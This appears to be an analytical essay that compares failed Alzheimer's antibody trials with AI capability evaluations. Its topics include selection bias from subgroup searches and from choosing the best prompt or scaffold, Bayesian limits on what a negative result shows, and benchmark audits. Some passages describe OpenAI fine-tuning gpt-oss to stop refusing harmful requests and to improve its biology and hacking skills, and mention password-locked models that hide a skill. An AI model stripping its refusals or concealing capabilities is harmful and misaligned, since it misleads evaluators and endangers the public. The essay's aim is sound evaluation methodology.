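Eli Lilly tested solanezumab, which binds soluble amyloid, at 400 mg every four weeks in two Phase III trials, EXPEDITION 1 and 2, each with about 1,000 people who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. According to *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, EXPEDITION 1 missed its endpoints for cognition and daily activities, but patients with mild disease did better on the cognitive tests if they took the drug. EXPEDITION 2 was still running, so the researchers changed its endpoint to cognition in patients with mild disease, but the trial missed that endpoint too.

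*Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that patients with mild Alzheimer's in EXPEDITION 2 showed a benefit in daily activities. Those in EXPEDITION 1 had benefited in cognition but not in daily activities. Either a small real effect or chance could produce this pattern.

Lilly then ran EXPEDITION 3 only in people with mild disease whose scan or spinal fluid test showed amyloid in the brain. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that over 80 weeks the scores of the 2,129 participants worsened by 6.65 points on solanezumab and 7.44 on placebo (p = 0.10). The decline was 11% smaller on the drug, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.75 points in the drug's favour to 0.15 against it. A small benefit is still possible, but choosing the patients better did not produce a clear one. Poor binding is an unlikely explanation,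 because the drug cut free soluble amyloid by 90%.

Researchers also tried treating people earlier and with more of the drug. The A4 trial enrolled people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and gave them up to 1,600 mg every four weeks, according to *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups*. After 240 weeks, cognitive scores had fallen by 1.43 points on solanezumab and 1.13 on placebo. The difference favored placebo but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* describes a similar result in people with an inherited form of the disease. The drug bound its target, but patients did no better.

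One remaining defence of the approach is that solanezumab hardly affects plaques. *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* reports that brain amyloid in A4 kept rising on the drug, though more slowly than on placebo. The trial's leader, Reisa Sperling, said that researchers may need to remove amyloid more aggressively, according to the Penn Memory Center. That may be right, but it supports trying a different antibody rather than running another trial of solanezumab.

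### Gantenerumab and trontinemab

Roche's gantenerumab removes plaques. Its first large trial, SCarlet RoAD, tested 105 mg and 225 mg every four weeks in people with early memory problems, and Roche stopped it when an interim analysis predicted failure. *Monoclonal antibodies and aptamers* reports that researchers still found clinical and biological effects that increased with dose, and took this as a reason to try higher doses.

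Roche tested higher doses of gantenerumab in two Phase III trials, GRADUATE I and II. The target dose was 1,020 mg every four weeks, more than four times the highest dose in SCarlet RoAD. According to *Gantenerumab*, a review written while the trials were running, Roche also confirmed that every participant had amyloid, raised the dose gradually over nine months to limit brain swelling, and chose patients likely to decline measurably during the trial. These choices made the trials a very fair retest of the idea that SCarlet RoAD failed because its doses were too low.

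Bateman, Smith and colleagues published the results in 2023. The endpoint was a dementia rating from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. After 116 weeks, patients on gantenerumab had declined by 0.31 points less than those on placebo in GRADUATE I (p = 0.10) and 0.19 points less in GRADUATE II (p = 0.30). The average difference was 0.25 points, or 7 to 8% less decline, with a p-value of about 0.05. Gantenerumab may therefore have a small effect, but the much higher dose did not produce the clear benefit its supporters had hoped for.

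The drug did reach the plaques. On brain scans, amyloid was 66 centiloids (the standard unit for amyloid) lower than on placebo in one trial and 56 lower in the other. But only 28% and 27% of treated patients fell below the threshold for a positive scan. Heidebrink and Paulson cite an argument that patients may benefit only after amyloid drops to normal levels, and then only after a delay. If so, even 1,020 mg was too little. But anyone can say the dose was too low after each failure, so this explanation is worth testing only if its supporters state beforehand how much amyloid a drug must remove and how soon patients should improve.

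Trontinemab may provide that test. Roche made it by attaching a component to gantenerumab that binds a receptor on the blood-brain barrier, which carries the antibody across. With some anti-amyloid antibodies, less than 1% of the antibody reaches the brain and spinal cord, and Roche estimates that the added component can raise that amount at least 50-fold, according to pharmaphorum's *Roche preps phase 3 for 'Brainshuttle' Alzheimer's drug*.

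Alzheimer Europe's *Long-term Phase Ib/IIa data and prevention trial design for trontinemab* (2026) reports that after 28 weeks, 92% of patients on 3.6 mg per kilogram and 65% on 1.8 mg per kilogram were below the threshold for a positive scan. Fewer than 5% had brain swelling on scans, compared with about 25% of gantenerumab patients in the GRADUATE trials. Trontinemab therefore seems to have solved the exposure problem.

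Nobody yet knows whether trontinemab slows the disease. The two Phase III trials are still running, and the update that Roche (2026) presented in November again came from the early study. If patients on trontinemab decline as fast as those on placebo despite losing nearly all their plaques, it will be hard to keep blaming gantenerumab's failure on its dose.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab also removes plaques. In an early trial with 165 participants, higher doses removed more amyloid, and after a year at 10 mg per kilogram the average scan was close to normal. Biogen then began two almost identical Phase III trials, EMERGE with 1,638 people and ENGAGE with 1,647. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with placebo.

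Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after a futility analysis, which estimates partway through whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success. According to Heidebrink and Paulson, the analysis relied on the incorrect assumptions that the drug would have a similar effect in both trials and that the effect would stay constant over time. Nobody revisited these assumptions when Biogen changed the doses during the trials.

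Six months later, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. High-dose patients had declined 22% less than placebo patients on the same dementia rating (1.35 points versus 1.74, p = 0.01). ENGAGE showed no benefit at either dose, and its high-dose group did slightly worse than placebo, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*.

Biogen had randomly assigned patients to the high dose in EMERGE from the start, so they were not a favourable subgroup it had searched for afterwards. Only the explanation for why ENGAGE should count for less came after the fact.

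The FDA's staff disagreed about that explanation. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reports that the agency's briefing document attributed ENGAGE's result partly to the dosing changes and to an uneven distribution of patients who were declining unusually fast. The agency's statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, was strong evidence that aducanumab worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen’s Alzheimer’s Treatment*. Ten voted no and one was uncertain when asked whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, taking the other studies into account. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* summarises their objections that the benefit in EMERGE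 might not be real and that nobody could disregard ENGAGE.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval. This pathway allows a drug onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate, a measure that should predict benefit to patients. Dunn (2021), who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, told the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* that plaque removal was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency had not asked the committee whether it was. Three committee members resigned, and congressional investigators later called the approval process "rife with irregularities".

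Several large American health systems declined to offer aducanumab, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024, Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial the FDA had required. Without that retest, the dispute about the dose was never directly resolved.

### Dose as an explanation for ENGAGE

The case for blaming the dose begins with documented changes to the dosing rules. Carriers of the gene variant APOE4 are more prone to brain swelling on these drugs, so Biogen at first limited their high dose to 6 mg per kilogram. It later raised the limit to 10 and let patients who had paused treatment because of swelling build back up to their target dose. The trials had enrolled patients at different rates, so the changes affected one trial more than the other. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*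 reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE received full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE. Biogen also found better results among the ENGAGE patients who joined after it raised the limit.

But the gap in dosing looks too small to explain the gap in results. Suppose that only fully dosed patients benefit, and by the same amount in both trials. EMERGE's advantage of 0.39 points would then predict an advantage in ENGAGE of

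$$0.39 \times \frac{22}{29} \approx 0.30$$

The observed advantage was about zero, so the difference in dosing explains only about 0.09 of the 0.39 points. The benefit could rise more steeply with dose than this calculation assumes. But Heidebrink and Paulson report that ENGAGE reduced brain amyloid about as much as EMERGE did, which is hard to reconcile with serious underdosing in ENGAGE alone.

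Chance is a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. EMERGE's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 points. If ENGAGE's was similar, two trials of an equally effective drug would differ by 0.39 points or more about one time in 15. Averaging the EMERGE and ENGAGE results gives a benefit of about 0.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.07.

Aducanumab is also unlikely to have had no effect. If the drug were inert, the chance that at least one of the two trials' four comparisons with placebo would reach p = 0.01 in its favour would be only about 2%. Lecanemab, another plaque-removing antibody, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and met all its endpoints, which makes some benefit from aducanumab more believable. It seems more plausible that aducanumab had a small effect in both trials, with chance raising the result in EMERGE and lowering it in ENGAGE, than that it worked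 well only at the full dose.

### Searching a failed trial

Biogen had one favourable result to explain. Researchers who search a failed trial for patients who benefited can make as many comparisons as they like. If a drug does nothing, and they test it in ten independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Half of the false results will make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one apparent benefit is about 22%. With twenty subgroups, it rises to about 40%. Real subgroups overlap, because the same patient can be old, female and severely ill, and this overlap lowers the chance somewhat for a given number of tests. Analysts can raise it again by trying other cutoffs and endpoints.

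The best subgroup also tends to show a large effect. If a trial of an inert drug is divided into ten equal subgroups, the best result will on average be about 1.5 times the effect the trial was designed to detect. A trial with 90% power is designed to detect an effect of 3.24 standard errors, as in the section on dose. Each subgroup has a tenth of the patients, so its standard error is about 3.16 times that of the whole trial. The best of the ten results will on average be 1.54 of these larger standard errors above zero, which gives a ratio of $1.54 \times 3.16 / 3.24 \approx 1.5$.

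Correcting for the search for subgroups makes real benefits harder to detect. Dyson (2021) shuffles the patients' characteristics 2,000 times in *An Application of the Patient Rule-Induction Method to Detect Clinically Meaningful Subgroups* to see how good a subgroup chance alone would produce. In simulated trials of 600 patients, the method had 80% power to detect a benefit when the hazard ratio in the right subgroup was 0.81 and the search included no irrelevant variables. With 100 irrelevant variables, the same power required a larger benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.57.

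Dyson also applied the method to a breast cancer trial in which adding the drug gemcitabine had made no difference overall (hazard ratio 0.97). Among patients with a certain pattern of variants in the BRCA1 gene, the hazard ratio was 0.59. The method accepts only groups that contribute 20% to 50% of the follow-up time, so the remaining patients must have had a hazard ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.6 for the overall result to be near 1. Either gemcitabine harms most patients and helps a minority, or chance explains much of the difference between the two groups, and only a new trial could show which.

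Some of these discoveries are real. *Beyond the P Value* describes a bladder cancer trial, IMvigor010, in which the immune therapy atezolizumab failed overall but appeared to help patients who still had tumour DNA in their blood after surgery (hazard ratio 0.58). A later trial, IMvigor011, enrolled only such patients and confirmed the benefit in 2025. The benefit had a good biological rationale, since tumour DNA in the blood is a sign that some cancer remains to be treated. Treating Alzheimer's early also had a reasonable rationale, but solanezumab's apparent benefit in a promising subgroup was not confirmed, even though the researchers had specified that subgroup in advance.

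Researchers looking for a dose that worked run an additional risk if they compare patients by how much treatment each actually received. *Beyond the P Value* cites a negative trial of radiotherapy after lung cancer surgery, in which 23.9% of the patients assigned to radiotherapy refused it. An analysis of those who followed the protocol favoured radiotherapy, but, as in VOICE, those patients may have been at lower risk to begin with.

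pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports two results from November 2026 that are at this stage. AriBio's pill AR1001 missed its endpoint in a Phase III trial with 1,535 patients, but the company reports 31% slower decline among those who took no other Alzheimer's drugs and plans to discuss a route to approval with the FDA. Biogen's diranersen slowed decline by 38% at 60 mg twice a year in a Phase II trial, although higher doses worked less well. 60 mg may be the best dose, but the best of several doses usually looks better in the trial used to select it than in the next one. Biogen plans to start Phase III in 2027. AR1001 also needs a new trial, restricted to patients who take no other Alzheimer's drugs, before the 31% can be treated as good evidence of a benefit.

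### Why people remember the revivals

Drugs that fail twice are usually forgotten, unlike those that fail once and then win approval with a new regimen, which get press releases, journal reviews and a place in textbooks. Pagoclone is a typical example that few people outside the field have heard of. According to *Drug repurposing*, its first developer studied it for anxiety in 1994, Pfizer licensed it but abandoned it for lack of robust evidence that it worked, and Endo Pharmaceuticals then tried it for stuttering before giving up too.

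Suppose companies retest 100 failed drugs and 15 succeed. If 80% of the successes become well-known case studies but only 5% of the failures do, there will be 12 well-known successes and about four well-known failures. Someone who knows only the case studies will think that about three quarters of retests succeed, when the true figure is 15%.

Case studies can also go out of date. *Drug repurposing*, published in 2022, presents aducanumab as a nearly abandoned therapy that Biogen revived by choosing a new dose. Biogen gave up the drug less than two years after the paper was published.

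The evidence needed is the share of all retested drugs whose earlier failure was overturned, but no study seems to have measured it. *Drug repurposing* cites reviews that put the success rate of repurposed drugs at about 30%, compared with 10% for new ones, and others that find no advantage. These figures don't measure that share, because repurposing includes trying an approved drug in a new disease, which is not a retest of a failure. The FDA later approved 47% of the drugs it had refused, but that figure doesn't measure it either, because many of them needed no new trial.

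### How strong elicitation can overstate ability

Evaluators who try hard to elicit an ability can make the same mistakes, for example by trying many prompts or scaffolds on a test and reporting the best score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of ten prompts is used. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of the ten scores will average about 58%. On 45 tasks, the number in CORE-Bench, the same selection would add about 11 points. The bias is smaller if the model succeeds on the same tasks every time, because the scores then vary less by chance.

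Selection among equally good options could easily account for gains of a few points, but it can't explain everything that elicitation achieves. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold, far more than such selection would produce. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, which costs far less than a second Phase III trial. They also need to publish comparisons that show no difference, as METR did when commercial scaffolds failed to beat its own.

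A second source of bias is counting a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Open-ended questions are much harder to guess, but the grader can still make mistakes. In the check by McFadyen and colleagues, the Humanity's Last Exam grader accepted only one wrong answer in 2,186. If its errors are independent, a model that used all 999 permitted submissions on wrong answers would have about a 37% chance of getting credit. Most attempts ended well before that, so the bias in the study was probably small.

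Evaluators are sometimes right to count a single success among many attempts, and here the analogy with subgroups is weakest. If a model produces a working attack on a computer system, the attack works no matter how many earlier ones failed, and a real attacker could also keep trying. One significant subgroup among ten doesn't prove that anyone benefited, because nobody knows what would have happened to those patients without the drug. When each result can be reliably checked, searching through many carries much less risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. Evaluators still have to report how many attempts the model needed, since a success that takes a thousand tries may be of little use to someone who can make only ten.

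A different problem with fine-tuning is that it can teach a model the skill the evaluator is trying to find. The experiments with password-locked models don't rule this out in other cases, because the researchers in those experiments knew that the skill already existed. One useful control is to give a weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. Evaluators should also keep the test tasks and close variants out of the training data, or the model may simply learn the answers.

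### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

If an evaluator wants to know what someone could do with a model after its release, it matters less whether training reveals a skill or teaches it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attempt.

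OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and cybersecurity skills. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This model practised biology tasks with a web browser and hacking challenges with tools to run code. OpenAI had the expertise and computing power to do this better than most people who might misuse the model, so the study was closer to GRADUATE's higher dose than to a routine safety test.

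The trained model still performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both areas. The trained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

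This is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failure with ordinary prompts would be, because the evaluators had tried to remove the most obvious causes of under-elicitation. The upward bias makes the result more convincing, because the model fell short even though any skill the training taught should have raised its score. OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed the release, but outside researchers can download the weights and try to get a higher score.

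The result applies to one model and the training methods of mid-2025. A team with better training data, a stronger scaffold or a larger inference budget might elicit more capability from the same weights. Unlike a company that withdraws a drug, OpenAI can't take back the copies people have already downloaded. The result is also weak evidence about newer open-weight models, which need the same kind of test before release.

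## How often a negative capability result is wrong

A test can miss a real effect or ability by chance or because of how it was run. The probability that a negative result is wrong depends on how often this happens and on how likely the effect or ability was before the test. Drug developers mostly have to assume these probabilities, but AI evaluators can measure some of them by rerunning failed tasks.

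### The calculation for a drug

As in the opening section, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a drug works despite a negative trial:

$$P(E \mid N) = \frac{p\,(1-w)}{p\,(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

$E$ means that the drug works at some dose patients can tolerate, and $N$ means that the trial was negative. The probability of $E$ before the trial is $p$. The power $w$ is the chance that the trial detects a working drug, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a useless drug passes. If the developer isn't sure about the dose, $w$ is an average:

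$$w = c\,w_1 + (1-c)\,w_0$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the dose was adequate, $w_1$ is the power at an adequate dose and $w_0$ is the power at a poor one.

Suppose $p$ is 50%, $\alpha$ is 2.5%, $w_1$ is 90% and $w_0$ is 37%, which is the power calculated earlier for a dose that delivers half the full effect. These inputs don't describe any real class of drugs.

| Probability that the dose was adequate | Average power | Chance that the drug works after a negative trial | Chance that a second trial at an adequate dose succeeds |
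|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 33% | 31% |

The last column shows the share of failures that companies would overturn if they retested them all at a good dose. In the middle row, 30% of drugs received a poor dose, but these drugs make up 73% of the working drugs that failed.

The result is just as sensitive to $p$. Burt and colleagues simulated drug development, assuming that a quarter of the drugs entering Phase II work. Their counts imply that 15% of Phase II failures and 39% of Phase III failures are drugs that work. The Phase III share is higher, even though Phase III trials are better, because Phase II has already removed most of the ineffective drugs.

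The 39% is probably too high. In the simulation, 62% of drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with 25 to 30% in the FDA's guide for patients. If 30% succeed and a working drug has the simulation's 81% chance of passing, about 10% of the failures are working drugs. But the low success rate could also mean that poor doses have reduced a working drug's chance of passing. If that chance is 50% and 30% of drugs still succeed, 43% of the failures are working drugs. We can't tell from the success rate alone which explanation is right.

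The formula also treats all negative trials alike, although a near miss leaves a much higher chance that the drug works than a result showing no effect. *Beyond the P Value* gives the example of KEYNOTE-789, a lung cancer trial in which the estimated risk of death was 16% lower with the treatment. The result was about 1.8 standard errors in the treatment's favour and missed a strict threshold. In a trial with 90% power and a prior of 50%, a result like that would leave a 64% chance that the drug has the effect the trial was designed to detect. A result of exactly zero would leave about 0.5%. The 9% in the table is an average over all negative results. Similarly, completing 30 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability than stopping after two.

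### The same rule for a model

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to attempts to make a model produce harmful output. It works for capabilities too. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

where $q_1$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model has the ability, and $q_0$ is the chance that it appears to succeed if the model doesn't. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single failure cuts the odds ninefold. If both are 0.9, a failure is no evidence at all. A set of prompts that succeed once in 1,000 tries on a high-risk model and once in 2,000 on a safer one would need about 4,400 failures to match that single failure.

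In most capability tests $q_0$ is close to zero, because a model without the skill rarely passes by luck. The strength of a negative result therefore depends almost entirely on $q_1$, which evaluators seldom know. They can estimate it with a positive control, by running the same set-up on a model known to have the skill.

The attempts also have to be independent, which they are not if they share a bad scaffold. Suppose the prior probability that the model has the ability is 50%, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success if it does. Five failures would reduce the probability to 7%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the scaffold can never elicit the ability. Five failures would then reduce the probability only to 26%, and fifty would reduce it to 23%, which is about as low as any number of failures with that scaffold could bring it.

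### Rerunning failed tasks

The alternative is to change the set-up and count how many failures become successes. If $a$ is the share of tasks solved in the first test and $b$ the share solved in the second, then

$$\text{overturned share} = \frac{b-a}{1-a}$$

This assumes that the model still solves every task it had solved before. The CORE-Bench scores from the section on scaffolds, first with the standard scaffold and then with Claude Code, give the following shares.

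| Model | First score | Second score | Overturned share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 62% | 31% to 79% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 32% | −7% to 57% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 21% | −11% to 44% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −18% | −75% to 20% |

The intervals treat the two runs as independent samples of 45 tasks. Only the interval for Opus 4.5 excludes zero. Its 62% figure does not include the grading corrections described in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which raise it to 91%.

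The share of failures reversed cannot be negative, so Opus 4.1 must have failed some tasks that it had previously solved. The other models may have done so too, in which case the formula understates how many failures they reversed. Opus 4.5 failed 26 tasks the first time and 10 the second, so it reversed at least 16 failures. It could have reversed all 26 if the 10 later failures were all tasks it had solved the first time.

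Counting every reversal would include some that happen by luck. If a model has a 42% chance of solving each task, a second run of the same test would reverse 42% of its failures and turn a similar number of successes into failures. The formula cancels out these gains and losses on average, but an evaluator who counts individual reversals should also rerun the old set-up to see how many occur without any change.

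*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored about 33% with a simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%, so the overturned share is about 44%.

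That figure depends on which failures are counted. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the model failed all 82 with both scaffolds, the better scaffold overturned about 58% of the failures on sound tasks. But the 62.2% was the best result on a public leaderboard, and Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds often contain knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and for writing tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from what the scaffold's developers knew about the tasks.

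The share of failures overturned also depends on how much work has gone into elicitation. The same researchers forecast scores for January 2026 with low and high elicitation. They predicted 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. These forecasts imply that high elicitation would overturn 72% of the low-elicitation failures on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on Cybench. The researchers attribute the narrower gap on Cybench to less work on eliciting good performance, so the 24% may be a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

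METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither commercial scaffold significantly changed the time horizon. This result isn't a score, so it doesn't give an overturned share. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier, less formal tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An average of the shares above would be too high because it would omit all of these comparisons.

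In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, models could submit answers repeatedly and kept their credit once any answer was correct, which avoids the problem of lost tasks. The average gains imply that later submissions corrected about 15% of failed first answers on FrontierMath, 22% on HealthBench, 23% on both Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, and 31% on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share was about 33% when the model learned whether each answer was right and 12% when it did not. Both conditions used the same models and questions, so even a small change in the retest can nearly triple the share.

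### BIG-Bench Hard and inverse scaling

Researchers were overturning negative results in this way well before models worked as agents. On BIG-Bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 language tasks, the best models beat the average human rater on 65% of the tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of the remaining tasks as BIG-Bench Hard. These 23 are not a random sample of what models couldn't do, because they also had to meet requirements such as having a human baseline, at least 103 examples and answers that are easy to mark (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023).

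Models including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had failed to beat the average rater on any of these 23 tasks when asked for an answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues then gave models a few worked examples that included the reasoning before the answer. With these examples, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 tasks (43%) and OpenAI's Codex on 17 (74%). PaLM's figure is the better estimate of under-elicitation because PaLM was among the models that had failed, while some of Codex's success may be due to differences between the models.

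The worked examples probably revealed an ability more than they taught one. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with faulty reasoning helped about as much as sound ones. But passing these tasks doesn't always prove that a model can reason, because some of them have shortcuts. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, describes one task that asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces. Three commands of a certain type always mean a triangle.

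Inverse scaling is a different kind of negative finding, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered cash prizes for tasks showing this effect. The contest received 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error. Small models usually copy the error, while larger ones more often correct it, which is the wrong answer.

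*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) retested the 11 tasks on versions of PaLM, the largest of which had about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the four downward trends U-shaped or flat.

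Seven of the 11 trends disappeared when a larger model was tested, and all 11 disappeared when the larger model was also given an example. But Wei and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the tasks were solved. On several, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, and on one the best model was close to chance. The retest refuted a prediction that performance would keep getting worse, which is easier than showing that a model can do the task. Examples with written-out reasoning improved performance further on some tasks, and on one they brought models of every size close to 100%.

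### Newer audits of failed tasks

In the largest recent retest, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks made from public exercises and exams, the reviewers examined 152 such failures and blamed the model for four. They traced the other 148 (97%) to the grader, the question or the official answer. On one question, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the official answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal.

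The 97% includes both failures that became successes and failures that were void. A failure becomes a success if the grader rejected a correct answer. It is void if the question has no definite answer, and it then doesn't show whether the model could have solved a sound version. On UGPhysics, one of the three benchmarks, faulty questions or official answers caused 18 of the 22 failures, and the grader caused only three.

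On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers removed faulty questions, reducing the total from 202 to 116. The first score is equivalent to about 96 correct answers and the second to about 91, so the score rose only because there were fewer questions. The reviewers had good reason to remove faulty questions, but on this benchmark they looked only at those the model had failed, so they could not have caught wrong answers that received credit.

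CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, provides a cleaner comparison. Experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The overturned share is therefore about 67%, provided the added assumptions and clearer wording did not make the questions easier. Ansari and colleagues say the repairs left the physics task as hard as before.

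In software, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises a benchmark in which OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its developers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. An AI judge read runs from four combinations of model and scaffold, decided whether each failure was due to the model or the task, and flagged 54 tasks. A separate check compared the instructions with the tests and reference solutions, without running anything, and flagged 161. Together they flagged 200, so reading the failures alone would have found only about a quarter of them. These are counts of tasks rather than failures, so they don't give the share of failures that were overturned either.

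Some failures hold up under this kind of scrutiny. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines command-line tasks that every recorded run had failed. Some runs clearly failed at the step that was meant to be hard, while others had trouble with the set-up or missing software. Some records were too incomplete to classify. The labels are provisional because an AI judge assigned them in a single pass, without a second expert to check each one.

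Almost all of these audits began with tasks that models fail. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) is more suitable for a general estimate because it drew 30 tasks at random from about 600 and ran two models on them. Experts reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails on tasks whose descriptions left out a detail that the grader required. At least 9% of the fails were therefore wrong, and the share would be 17% if half of the verdicts were fails. The sample is small, only one expert rated each task, and the experts worked for the organisation that built the benchmarks.

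### Why these shares are not a general rate

The overturned shares in this section range from −18% to 91%, excluding the physics audit's 97%. Part of this spread is arithmetic. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and every model fails them. If a model solves half of the sound tasks, broken tasks account for 18% of its failures. If it solves 95% of them, broken tasks account for 69%. A stronger model therefore has a higher share of mistaken failures on the same benchmark.

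The cases were also noticed for particular reasons. Carlini reported his CORE-Bench result because the gain was large, and the physicists began their audit because the published scores didn't match their experience of the models. Starace instead measured scaffold effects under a plan fixed in advance. Opus 4.7's scores of 56% and 84% on the harder questions give an overturned share of 64%, but that compares the worst scaffold with the best for the model with the largest gap. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

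It matters for drugs, too, which failures get another try. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) reports that companies resubmitted only 87 of the 151 drugs the FDA had first refused. The FDA later approved 71, which is 47% of the refused drugs but 82% of those resubmitted.

Tasks within a benchmark are also correlated. One unsuitable scaffold can cause dozens of failures, and replacing it can reverse them together. If the correlation between failures is 0.3, Opus 4.5's 26 failures on CORE-Bench contain about as much information as three independent ones. The four CORE-Bench rows are not separate studies either, since they share the same tasks and pair of scaffolds. All the results in this section may amount to no more than a dozen independent retests.

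Finally, the same share of overturned task failures can correspond to very different error rates for claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails ten tasks that all require the same skill, and a better test would overturn 20% of such failures. If the failures are independent, there is an 89% chance that the better test would overturn at least one, which would refute the claim that the model can't use the skill at all. If they all have the same cause, the chance is only 20%.

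Broad claims are easier to refute than narrow ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half of the abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about AI in general, and a success by any model could overturn such a conclusion. A narrower claim, such as that a model solves fewer than half of a set of tasks with a stated scaffold and budget, could hold even if many individual failures were later reversed. To learn how often negative claims are wrong, evaluators would have to sample the claims and decide in advance what would refute each one.

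### Applying a drug rate to AI

Someone without good AI data might borrow a rate from medicine. Whether that makes sense depends on several differences between drugs and models.

The clearest difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is the cost of a retest. Burt and colleagues assumed $40 million for a Phase II study and $163 million for a Phase III study, while the leaderboard's CORE-Bench run with Claude Code cost $87. Companies can afford to retest only the drugs they still believe in, so the record of drug retests is skewed towards drugs that were more likely to succeed. AI evaluators could avoid this bias by rerunning a random sample of failures. But cheap retests also let people keep trying until something passes, so an estimate of how often negative AI results are wrong has to include the retests that changed nothing.

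Toxicity limits how far a company can raise a drug's dose, while the main limit on a token budget is its price. Longer reasoning does lower accuracy on some tasks, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses tasks built to show this effect, so its results don't establish how common it is. If the effect is rare, a failure caused by a small token budget should be easier to overturn than one caused by a low dose, and the rate at which drug failures are overturned would be too low an estimate for AI.

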